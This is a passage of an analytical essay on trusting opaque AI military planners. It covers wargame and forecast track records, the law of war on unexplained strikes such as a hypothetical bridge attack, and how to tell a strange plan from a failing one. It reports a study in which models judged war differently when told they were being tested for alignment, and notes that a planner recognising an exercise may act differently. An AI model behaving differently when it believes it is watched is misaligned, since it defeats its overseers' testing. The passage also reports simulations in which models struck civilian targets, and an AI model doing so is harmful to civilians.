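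AI can also play the enemy. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and other officers faced a Russia played by ChatGPT in an invented Arctic crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the AI coordinated military, economic and diplomatic pressure well enough to divide the allies. But specialists on Russia found it more logical and measured than the Kremlin, and it never made a direct nuclear threat. This was partly because the designers' instructions penalised escalation and the model was old. No Russian officials took part. A newer model with better instructions might seem more Russian, but without such officials, the specialists could still only judge whether it matched their own idea of Russia.

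The strait planner might learn to beat an enemy that always weighs its likely losses, then face a leader who cares more about avoiding humiliation. Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, wargaming researchers at RAND, accept AI in games on familiar topics, where people can check the results by other means. But in *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, 2025), they warn that using it to impersonate an enemy's leaders risks "a dangerous mirage of knowledge".

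The planner itself may also behave differently in an exercise. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from about 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but only eight with it. Most exercises would not tell the planner so directly that it was being tested, but a planner that recognised an exercise might weigh success and casualties differently than it would in a war.

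### Thousands of simulated campaigns

A force that replaces all the players with software can run a campaign thousands of times and measure very precisely how often the plan works in the simulation. If the simulation wrongly assumes that the enemy cannot move launchers at night, ten thousand more runs will not correct the mistake.

Language models can now write such simulations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested the accuracy of these simulations on games with known rules. Of the 135 game models that the language models wrote, 134 passed mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference version. Even a planner that perfectly searched one of the other models could choose badly in the real game.

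A track record also depends on the choice of scenarios. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a language-model agent in 16 wargame scenarios against standard computer opponents. Its win rate averaged 41 percent but ranged from 5 to 65 percent across scenarios. The agent won about 53 percent of games in its eight best scenarios and 30 percent in its eight worst, so the choice of scenarios could put the same agent's win rate above or below half.

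Simpson mentions simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0. Five wins imply a success rate of at least 55 percent, but only under that simulation's conditions. The AI favoured head-on gun attacks, which human pilots avoid partly because of the risk of collision. Nobody dies in a simulated collision, so the same tactics might not work as well in real combat.

### Campaigns from the history books

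A staff could give the planner the situation before a past campaign and see what it proposes. This uses real geography and a real enemy, but the planner's training data probably includes how the campaign ended. If it suggests attacking France through the Ardennes in 1940, it may be repeating what Germany did rather than working out a plan from the situation.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* how even a vague memory of an outcome can inflate a model's score. Let *h* be the probability the model would give an event without any memory of the outcome, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If memory closes a share *w* of the gap between *h* and *y*, the forecast becomes (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*, and its squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)². Suppose the model would have given a landing a 20 percent chance of success without any memory of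 it, and the landing succeeded. The squared error would have been 0.64. If memory closes half the gap, the forecast rises to 60 percent and the error falls to 0.16, a quarter as much.

The distortion is largest for campaigns whose outcomes surprised people at the time and that the training text covered well. Instructors also like to teach these campaigns. Obscure campaigns would be a fairer test, but their records are often too thin to reconstruct what each side knew.

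Zhang and Stadie found that comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended doesn't work as a test for memorisation. They gave five leading models only questions whose answers came after their training, and four still did better on the older questions, apparently because they knew more about the period just after their training than about later months. A better method is to compare the planner with a similar model whose training ended before the campaign. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that the choice of questions can give away answers, because people tend to ask about things that happened. For example, a planner tested only on famous surprise attacks would learn to expect one.

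Even without these problems, history records only the result of the plan a commander carried out. If the planner proposes a different plan, the staff needs a simulation to score it, and the score is again only as accurate as the simulation.

### Small operations

Small operations, such as escorting a convoy or recapturing an outpost, test the planner against a real enemy. A force at war might carry out 40 of them in a few months. They measure how well the planner understands that enemy's habits and how well its orders work despite bad weather and broken equipment.

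Convoy missions may be weak evidence of how good the planner's strategy is. An enemy will often let a convoy through without showing what it would do to keep the strait closed, and it may save its best weapons for the main battle. Commanders would also tend to give the planner easier missions at first. Success in those would show that it can plan convoys, but the strait plan depends on judging whether an airfield is worth losing. The most informative operations would be ones in which the planner and the staff disagreed and the force could recover from a wrong choice.

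### Counting forecasts instead of campaigns

A campaign has only one final result, but a planner could record 300 forecasts over 60 days by making five a day. Suppose the planner gives certain events an 80 percent chance and the staff gives them 50 percent. About 18 independent forecasts would be enough to tell who was right, while it would take 37 campaigns to tell a planner that succeeds 70 percent of the time from a staff that succeeds 50 percent of the time.

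The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 and one of 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best average score by stating its real beliefs, so the Brier score is harder to game than a count of correct predictions.

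AI systems already forecast well, but short records can mislead. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. That comparison depends on human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had been settled. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster whose estimates contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect one 24 percent of the time over 50 questions.

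A forecaster may also score well by copying other people's predictions. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten those prices, after allowing for the number of tests. That allowance is necessary because about 16 of 527 people guessing at random would get five yes-or-no questions right in a row. Financial firms face the same problem when they test many trading strategies on old prices and keep the best.

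The strait planner could similarly score well by repeating the staff's intelligence estimates. The staff should therefore write down its own forecasts first, keep them from the planner, and compare the two where they differ. The staff should also avoid counting one event many times, because if the enemy sends launchers to the island, 20 forecasts about the move might all come true together.

Forecasts mainly test whether the planner understands what will happen under its plan. They can't directly show that the plan is better than keeping the airfield. But a planner that repeatedly made better forecasts about this enemy than the staff did would deserve more trust when it predicted the effects of withdrawing. A record of such forecasts is probably the most useful one a force could build quickly.

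### The real enemy, and the generals' records

Simpson objects to all evidence from exercises. A missile can be tested on a range, but a planner is useful only if it predicts what a particular enemy will do, and the real enemy does not take part in exercises. The problem continues during the war because each side changes its methods in response to the other, so ten successes in the first month might be little evidence of how the planner will perform in the sixth month. This is a strong argument against relying on exercises alone, but a weaker one against forecasts recorded during the war, since those would show fairly soon if the planner had stopped understanding the enemy.

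One reply is that human generals have even shorter track records. Many are given a major campaign without having commanded one before, and nobody requires them to win 59 first. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the Blue commander in Millennium Challenge, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and he was promoted to four-star general soon afterwards. He told Zenko that his superiors must have decided he had learned something.

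The reply is right that armed forces have never demanded statistical proof. The staff's 50 percent estimate for its own plan isn't based on a long record either, so it would be unfair to hold only the planner to that standard. But a general's record includes some 30 years of smaller decisions, which other officers watched and could question. Even with that record, armies sometimes choose badly and dismiss generals during a war. As with loyalty, armies have long experience with officers but none with a new kind of planner, so more of the evidence has to come from the planner's own results.

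### When the supplier updates the planner

Bell was the same man after he learned from his defeat, but a supplier that retrains a planner to correct a mistake may change much else about it. The gap between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks shows how poorly one version's record may predict the next version's performance. Chupilkin adds that companies can change the models they offer online without telling users, so a headquarters might not know that its planner's record belonged to an earlier version.

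The force could run the new version through the old exercises and see how often it makes the same choices as its predecessor. If the two agree on most disputed plans, the commander might count each earlier success as half a success. Ten successes would then count as five, and the lower bound would fall from 74 to 55 percent.

Keeping the old version would preserve its track record, but its training would have ended before the enemy's latest weapons and tactics appeared, and it would have to learn about them from intelligence reports. A force could instead run both versions during the war, act on the old one's plans, and score the new one's forecasts until the new one had its own track record.

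## Does the law of war allow attacks under a plan the commander cannot explain?

A good track record might convince a commander that the strait plan will work, but the plan could still include unlawful attacks. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to each attack separately. No treaty requires a commander to be able to explain a campaign. But the people who order an attack have to judge what it will achieve and whom it will hurt, and that is hard if they do not know what the attack is for.

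### Duties of those who plan or decide

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 lists the precautions that those who plan or decide upon an attack must take. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has also compiled a numbered list of customary rules, and an outline in its online casebook matches these rules to the duties in Article 57.

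| Duty | Protocol I | Customary rule | What the staff needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | What is at the target now |
| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | How each option would affect civilians |
| Refrain if civilian harm would be excessive | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 | The harm and the military advantage |
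| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 | Whether the target, harm or advantage has changed |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 57(2)(c) | 20 | Who is in danger |
| Among targets of similar advantage, choose the least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | 21 | The advantage of each target |

An officer can find out whether a building is a school without knowing why an AI planner chose it as a target. Being unable to explain the plan is a legal problem only where a duty depends on the attack's military advantage.

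According to *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, 174 states are party to the Protocol. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, so only those of its rules that are also customary law bind them. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) concludes that state practice has made proportionality a customary rule in wars between states and in civil wars.

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy. Giving up the island airfield, the most puzzling step in the strait plan, is not an attack, so it raises no question of proportionality. The force would still have to take "constant care" to spare the people who live on the island, because that duty covers all military operations.

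### The school at Minab

A strike on a school at Minab killed about 120 children, the worst known civilian loss linked to AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war, but opacity had little to do with it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software, Maven, was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

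If the reports are right, the failure was in verifying the target. Anyone could have understood the reason for attacking a military site, but somebody needed to check whether this site was still military. That required recent information about the building, not an explanation of the campaign.

Less checking is feasible for troops under fire than for a headquarters that plans a strike in advance. But lack of time to check targets is a weak excuse for a force that chooses to strike as fast as the Americans did in Iran. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

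### A bridge far from the strait

Suppose the strait plan includes destroying a road bridge 80 miles inland on day 15. Enemy army lorries cross it twice a week. The staff expects the strike to kill six civilians, which most officers would think too many for delaying a few lorries. The planner estimates that without the strike the campaign's chance of success would fall from 70 to 67 percent because of effects in later weeks, but nobody can explain how the bridge is connected to the strait.

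The bridge can be a lawful target. Under Article 52, a military objective must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage. Delaying the lorries is a small advantage, but it would be enough if no civilians were nearby. The commander needs the planner's extra three points only to justify the six deaths.

An ICRC report on a meeting of legal and military experts collects the main interpretations of "concrete and direct". In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC wrote that the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close", and that commanders should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or appear only in the long term. A British military manual requires an advantage that is "identifiable and quantifiable" and flows directly from the attack. The planner has quantified the advantage of destroying the bridge,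 but nobody has identified what that advantage is.

The report also states that those planning and carrying out the attack must be able to state the advantage clearly. This requirement would rule out the strike, but it comes from two legal scholars and is not in the treaty. The ICRC published the report but did not adopt all of its views.

The commander's best reply is that the bridge should be judged as part of the whole attack. Ten states, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. The usual example is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields in the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect the invasion there instead of in Normandy. Someone who did not know about the deception might have seen almost no point in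 destroying one of those bridges.

But the Allied planners did know about it. The ten declarations let a commander count the combined advantage of several attacks, but they do not say he can count an advantage that nobody can describe.

There is also a limit to how much a commander may treat as one attack. One scholar would include the whole campaign. The experts at the ICRC meeting thought the attack had to be a finite operation with defined limits, since almost any strike could be justified if it only had to help win the war. Some added that the advantage is the attack's contribution to victory. If victory itself counted, it would seem to outweigh any number of civilian deaths. The three points at least measure a contribution, although over 60 days.

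A commander who counts an attack's later gains should also count the later deaths. The experts discussed an attack that was part of a plan to destroy all the enemy's command posts, and said the commander would have to consider the civilian harm from all those attacks together. Suppose the planner predicts 90 civilian deaths in the campaign with the bridge strike and 60 in the best campaign without it. The three-point gain would then come with 30 additional civilian deaths instead of six.

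### How direct is direct?

The experts disagreed about how closely the attack and its advantage must be connected. One proposed that the attack as a whole should produce the advantage in a single causal step. Several others objected that commanders look at the entire situation and do not count steps. Some preferred requiring a clear causal relation.

In another part of the meeting, an expert gave the example of sinking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which could raise the world price of oil. That could strain the budgets of countries that import it, which might then cut bread subsidies, and some of their poorest people might die of malnutrition. The expert thought these deaths too remote for a commander to consider.

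This is a problem for the bridge strike. The Protocol requires the advantage to be direct but does not require the same of the harm. If deaths that result only through such a long chain of events do not count against an attack, an equally remote advantage should not count in its favour. The planner's chain from the strike to the advantage might be short, but the commander has no way of knowing.

Uncertainty also reduces the advantage. The experts considered a building that had a 50 percent chance of containing an enemy commander. Some thought this chance added to the advantage of a strike, but less than his confirmed presence would. By the same reasoning, if the commander of the strait plan is 60 percent confident in the planner's figure, and the strike gains nothing if the figure is wrong, the three points are worth 1.8. The experts also suggested that a huge advantage should not count at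 all if it is extremely unlikely.

### What a reasonable commander could rely on

The best-known test of proportionality comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried a general who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. Under this test, an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties.

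The test gives some support to a commander who relies on a proven planner, because the planner's record and estimate are part of the information on which the test depends. Some armed forces already use computer estimates of civilian casualties, and few commanders could reproduce the calculations. Australia and New Zealand have declared that a concrete and direct advantage means a "bona fide expectation" that the attack will contribute to its objective. A commander could honestly expect that if the planner had correctly forecast the effects of 200 earlier strikes. If its plans also killed fewer civilians than the staff's plans, it might even be unreasonable to ignore them.

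Subordinates also often carry out attacks without knowing the wider plan. One scholar cited in the ICRC report argues that individuals in a coordinated operation cannot judge proportionality from their own part alone. Someone above them can make that judgment, but nobody at any level knows what the bridge strike is for.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, argues that the law requires individuals to determine whether an attack is lawful. It accepts that commanders may use AI tools, and that these may help to reduce civilian harm, but it says that a person who attacks solely because of a system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp".

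The three points might include advantages that the law does not allow anyone to count. The experts excluded purely political gains, and generally agreed that psychological effects on civilians do not count either. One of them said that even forcing the enemy to negotiate is not a military advantage. The Protocol also prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, and the charges against Galić included terror. A planner told only to open the strait might have found that destroying bridges makes life so hard for civilians that their government gives in. Its estimate would rise by the same three points as if the strike had trapped enemy launchers.

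The staff could test for this by changing the simulation so that the enemy government ignores civilian suffering. If the benefit of destroying the bridge disappears, the commander should not count it. If the benefit remains, one unlawful explanation is less likely, but the staff still does not know the real explanation.

The duty to cancel an attack is also harder to meet when the plan is unexplained. Perhaps the strike is useful only while a certain enemy unit is east of the river. An officer who knew this would call off the aircraft when the unit crossed, but one who knew only the planner's estimate of the benefit would let them continue. The staff could have the planner repeat the estimate an hour before the attack, which would help if it had the latest reports, but the commander would again be relying on an unexplained judgment.

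A court might find an opaque strike hard to assess. The tribunal's trial judges found Croatian shelling in 1995 disproportionate, but the appeal judges noted that the trial judges had made no concrete assessment of the military advantage. In another case, the appeal judges called it a legal error to find attacks disproportionate without first determining the advantage. Judges could not easily determine the advantage of striking the bridge if neither the planner's developers nor the commander could say what the strike was meant to achieve. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive in relation to the "overall" advantage. A commander might therefore escape conviction for an attack that broke the Protocol.

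No court is known to have decided such a case. The more convincing view is that someone must be able to say what advantage the attack is expected to bring, at least when it is likely to kill civilians. Even if earlier plans have worked well, nobody can tell without such a statement whether the advantage is military, whether it is direct, or whether it still exists when the aircraft take off.

This would still leave much of the strait plan lawful. An officer can say that destroying a missile launcher leaves the enemy with 11 instead of 12, and that may justify the strike even if nobody knows why the planner wants it done on day 15. If the force attacked the bridge at three in the morning, when the staff expects no civilians nearby, delaying the lorries would be enough to justify the attack without the three points.

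### What governments have agreed

International proposals have dealt more with weapons than with plans. Debate over the past decade has centred largely on autonomous weapon systems, according to a submission to the UN by scholars of AI in targeting, published by the Asser Institute. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain them. It asks for less from AI that supports decisions, including AI that recommends military strategy. Developers should let users challenge the output and understand the causal link between inputs and outputs. Armed forces should use each system only for tasks on which they have rigorously tested it. An opaque planner would not meet these recommendations, but they are not binding.

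In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, in which states strongly supported applying existing international law. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises the views that governments then submitted, without affecting their individual positions. Agreeing that the law applies does not settle how to apply it to the bridge, because the commander and his critics could both cite the same article.

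In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called for a binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports their warning that even arms manufacturers want clearer law.

In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human. In British targeting, a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose support the force needs. The policy adviser would have as much trouble with the bridge as the lawyer, because neither could say what the force would gain by striking it.

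### Testing language models on the law

A force might hope to avoid some of these problems by using a planner that knows the law, and language models recall it well when tested. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 percent, and the worst averaged 81.1 percent. One question asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer restates the proportionality rule, so the model does not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

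Choosing targets is harder than answering multiple-choice questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 play governments in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, including GPT-4o, which had scored well on the multiple-choice test. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on, with the average score for expected casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A 60-day campaign would leave much more time for a planner's acceptance of civilian harm to grow.

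*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92 percent of the decisions where a legal limit applied, while the smallest models complied in 31 to 38.5 percent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total. Compressing one small model to run on limited hardware reduced its compliance from 31 to 7.5 percent.

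All these models are out of date, and current ones may do better. The scoring in WARBENCH is also open to question, because three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, served as the judges. They followed checklists written by military lawyers for comparing the expected advantage with the expected harm. Such a checklist could not settle the bridge case, because someone would first have to specify the expected advantage.

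Li and colleagues found that models that identified more of the legal limits also obeyed them more often. They concluded that most violations came from failing to identify a limit, not from ignoring one. A force could therefore have a separate model list every school, hospital and water plant near each target before an officer reviews the strike. The officer would still have to check the list against recent photographs.

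## How can a plan that looks like a failure be told from one that is failing?

In the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee played move 78. AlphaGo answered badly and lost. According to IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo*, commentators wondered whether the program's unexpected moves were mistakes or a strategy that would win again. Three days earlier, they had watched AlphaGo play move 37, which had looked just as wrong.

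AlphaGo's own estimates were no better a guide. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis as saying that the program made its mistake at move 79, when it put its chance of winning at around 70 percent. The estimate did not drop until move 87. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond reviewed the game carefully and decided that Lee's move 78 didn't work, although it somehow provoked the reply that lost the game.

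AlphaGo's developers already knew about this weakness. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the program's lead researcher explains that AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion in about one game in five. A delusion was a gap in its knowledge that lasted for tens of moves. Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for that reason.

### The dead stones in game five

Two days later, around move 58 of the last game, AlphaGo let a group of its own stones die when it could have saved them. Silver said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team felt sure this was another delusion, and realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo had been right to expect a win.

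Fan, Gu and Zhou, in *Challenge Match*, found in the program's data that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed when the stones died. AlphaGo could still threaten to reconnect the dead stones, which helped it make a large gain at the bottom of the board a few moves later. Its estimate was above 70 percent by move 68 and 92 percent by move 144. But Fan and colleagues think AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game early. Letting the stones die may have been a mistake that was too small to affect the result.

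Silver concluded that people should trust a system once it judges better than they do. That advice would have been wrong in game four, when AlphaGo's estimate was also about 70 percent even though the program was in serious trouble. A planner that relies on a false assumption will use it in its estimate too, so a commander who checks every morning whether the campaign is going well may get the same answer from a sound planner and a mistaken one.

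The one-in-five figure would have been more useful to the team. If delusions were that common, the loss of the stones had to be four times as likely in a game with a delusion as in one without even to raise the chance of a delusion to 50%.

AlphaGo also gave up points for two other reasons. Near the end of game two it conceded some points, which many commentators called a mistake. Irpan (2016), who blogged about the match, argued that AlphaGo was consolidating, accepting a small certain loss to avoid the risk of a bigger one. Late in game four, AlphaGo played strange moves because it was behind. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes them as apparent attempts to test Lee, which only lost more points. So the planner's estimate of its chances helps somewhat in interpreting a strange order. The order is probably a gamble if the estimate has already collapsed,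 but it might be either brilliant or mistaken if the estimate is still high.

Game four contained a warning nine moves before AlphaGo's estimate fell. Google reported that AlphaGo had given Lee's move 78 a tiny probability, so it had badly misjudged what Lee would do. One surprise doesn't prove much, since unlikely moves are usually bad. But people could compare the move with AlphaGo's prediction without understanding the position.

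### Vicksburg and the Aisne

Human commanders have also carried out plans that their own side thought were failing. In April 1863 the Union general Ulysses Grant set out to capture Vicksburg, a Confederate fortress on the Mississippi. House Divided, a Civil War website at Dickinson College, describes how he sent ships past its guns, ferried his army across the river south of it, and cut himself off from his supply base. His subordinate William T. Sherman opposed the plan and, according to Teaching American History's *Another Tale of May*, felt obliged to put his doubts in writing.

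President Lincoln doubted a different part of the campaign. He had wanted Grant to get below Vicksburg, and then expected him to continue downriver and join another Union army, but Grant turned north-east. After the city surrendered on 4 July, Lincoln wrote in *Abraham Lincoln to Ulysses Simpson Grant, July 13, 1863* that he had feared the turn was a mistake and that "you were right and I was wrong."

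In the same letter Lincoln recalled that he had never had any faith in the Yazoo Pass expedition, one of Grant's earlier attempts to reach Vicksburg, beyond a general hope that Grant knew better. The expedition failed, so Lincoln's doubts were right about that plan but wrong about the later one. He could not have told from his unease in May whether the plan then under way was failing.

In April 1917 General Robert Nivelle, the French commander-in-chief, attacked the German lines on the river Aisne. Euronews' *The Nivelle Offensive* (2014) reports that he predicted the Allies would break through within 48 hours. Beforehand, two of his senior generals doubted that the troops would get past the second German line. Nivelle threatened to resign, and the government let him go ahead on the understanding that he would stop if he did not break through.

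The attack began on 16 April. Cowan's *Holding Out* cites the German official history's judgment that the breakthrough had clearly failed by that evening. Nivelle kept attacking until 9 May. He had expected about 10,000 casualties, but by 25 April there were 134,000. Mutinies followed in the French army.

Early results separated Grant's good plan from Nivelle's bad one, but the existence of critics did not, since both men had competent ones. Library of America (2013) notes that Grant won five battles within three weeks in May, which would have been unlikely if his plan was as reckless as Sherman feared. Nivelle's forecast failed within two days. Grant's lack of a supply line must have looked alarming from Washington, but he had accepted it as part of the plan.

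Nivelle's captures were weak evidence for his plan. By 20 April the French had taken 20,000 prisoners and 147 guns, more than earlier offensives had led people to expect, but an attack that size could take many prisoners without breaking through.

The Germans had misread a setback of their own a week earlier. On 9 April, British and Canadian troops at Arras made the longest one-day Allied advance since trench warfare began. Cowan describes something like panic among the Germans, and the commander of the forces facing the British asked in his diary whether it made sense to continue the war. But the British made little further progress, and the Germans held. Cowan also warns against treating the Allied offensive as doomed from the start, since different decisions by its commanders would almost certainly have brought much better results.

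### Misses that count and losses that do not

Even a severe setback is evidence that a plan is failing only if, by Bayes' rule, it is more likely when the plan is failing than when it is working.

Suppose the commander approved the strait plan with 70 percent confidence that it was sound, meaning that its chance of success was the 70 percent the planner estimated. The planner has recorded four milestones, which are dated forecasts. One is that the enemy will have missiles on the abandoned island by day 20. Each forecast has a 0.8 probability of coming true if the plan is sound and 0.4 if it is not.

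The odds that the plan is sound start at 7 to 3. Each milestone met multiplies them by 0.8/0.4, or 2. Each one missed multiplies them by 0.2/0.6, or one third. After one success and three misses, in any order, the odds are

7/3 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 14/81

which is a probability of about 15 percent.

| Milestones missed, out of four | Probability that the plan is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 86% |
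| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 3% |

A single miss is little cause for concern, because even a sound plan has a 59 percent chance of missing at least one of the four. But a sound plan has only about a 3 percent chance of missing three or more, compared with 48 percent for an unsound one.

Giving up the airfield on day 12 leaves the probability that the plan is sound at 70 percent. The plan orders the withdrawal, so the airfield is lost whether the plan is sound or not, and the odds are multiplied by 1. The staff may find this hard to accept, because that will probably be the worst day of the campaign so far, and some of them predicted it would feel like this. How the withdrawal goes can still be evidence. If the planner forecast the loss of no more than two aircraft and the force lost nine, the staff should count that as a missed milestone. A miss on day 12, before any other result, would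 lower the probability from 70 to 44 percent.

The planner can supply the 0.8, but the 0.4 has to come from people who doubt the plan. Before the campaign begins, they need to write down how likely each milestone would be if the planner were wrong. If they decide that the enemy would do most of these things anyway and put the figure at 0.6, three misses in four would lower the probability that the planner is right to 28 percent instead of 15.

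The calculation also assumes that the milestones are independent. If one storm caused all three misses, they should count as one miss, and with the one milestone the force met, the probability would be about 61 percent. The staff should therefore choose milestones that depend on different things, such as the enemy's launchers, the pace of minesweeping and the behaviour of a neutral port.

A plan that is probably unsound can still succeed. If an unsound strait plan has a 20 percent chance of success, three misses out of four lower the overall chance of success from 55 to 27 percent. That drop alone doesn't determine whether the commander should stop, because the force no longer has the airfield and its other options may now be worse too.

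### Forecasts that cannot fail

None of this works if the forecasts are vague. If a planner predicts that the enemy will have lost the initiative by day 20, officers who believe in the plan will find signs of that in almost any week's reports. If they would call the forecast correct 90 percent of the time whether or not the plan was sound, their verdict is not evidence for the plan. Nivelle's 48-hour forecast was much better because anybody with a map could see that it had failed. A staff can test each milestone in advance by asking the plan's strongest supporter and its strongest critic to agree on which photograph or report would show whether it had been met.

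A precise forecast also loses its value if the planner can change it afterwards. Suppose the planner may extend each missed deadline twice, and the chance of success is the same in every period. A sound plan would then meet 99 percent of its milestones and an unsound one 78 percent. Meeting a milestone would multiply the odds that the plan is sound by only 1.27, compared with 2 if no extensions were allowed, and the commander would see most milestones met either way. Nivelle changed the objective itself. He had promised a breakthrough, but after a week he was fighting for a ridge and for ground near Reims. The French captured part of the ridge in early May, but that was no evidence for the breakthrough.

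Some revisions to a forecast are reasonable. If a storm grounds every aircraft for three days, the dates in a forecast about aircraft should move back. The planner should list the acceptable reasons for revision beforehand. The staff can use any later revision for planning, but should keep scoring the original forecast.

### Signs the enemy controls

Grant used an elaborate deception, including a cavalry raid through Mississippi, to keep the Confederate commander, John Pemberton, from looking south of Vicksburg. Dummy launchers on the island could mislead the staff in the same way and make the day-20 milestone useless. The enemy could also hide real launchers to make a working plan appear to be failing, in the hope that the commander would abandon it.

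Deception is harder if the enemy doesn't know what the staff is watching for, so the staff should protect its list of milestones as carefully as the plan. It should also prefer signs that are hard to fake. Dummy launchers are cheap to build. A channel that the force's own minesweepers have cleared and its ships then use is much better evidence, although the enemy could lay more mines the next night. If launchers on the coast stop firing, that evidence falls in between, because an enemy might hold fire for a few days to lure ships into range, but not for long if it wants to keep the strait closed.

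### When the evidence comes last

Some plans give almost no sign of whether they are working until they are nearly over. During game two, even AlphaGo's developers shared the commentators' uncertainty. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said afterwards that his team had been less than confident towards the end, although the program's estimate of its chances of winning kept rising.

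Suppose the withdrawal from the island is meant to produce its benefit on day 55, and everything the planner forecasts before then would also happen under a bad plan. On day 54 the commander's confidence in the plan should still be 70 percent, whether there have been six quiet weeks or six weeks of complaints from the ships' crews. In practice it would probably change with the mood at headquarters.

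The staff could ask the planner what has to change between day 12 and day 55 for the withdrawal to succeed. Perhaps the enemy must burn fuel to supply the island, in which case its fuel stocks should be falling by day 30, and satellites might be able to detect this. If the planner can't name any observation before day 55 that it expects and the plan's critics do not, the commander who orders the withdrawal is committing the force to the whole campaign. The strait plan needed 60 percent confidence to beat the staff's own plan, and that figure already assumed that the force would carry on to the end whatever happened. A plan whose faults could be seen by day 20, while the force still had a good alternative, would deserve approval at somewhat lower confidence.

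## What can be learned from the oversight of trading strategies that nobody can explain?

Some investment firms trade on patterns in market data without knowing what causes them. The firms, their lenders and their regulators therefore need ways to control a strategy that nobody can explain. Some of these methods would also suit a commander who cannot understand a plan.

### Trading without a reason

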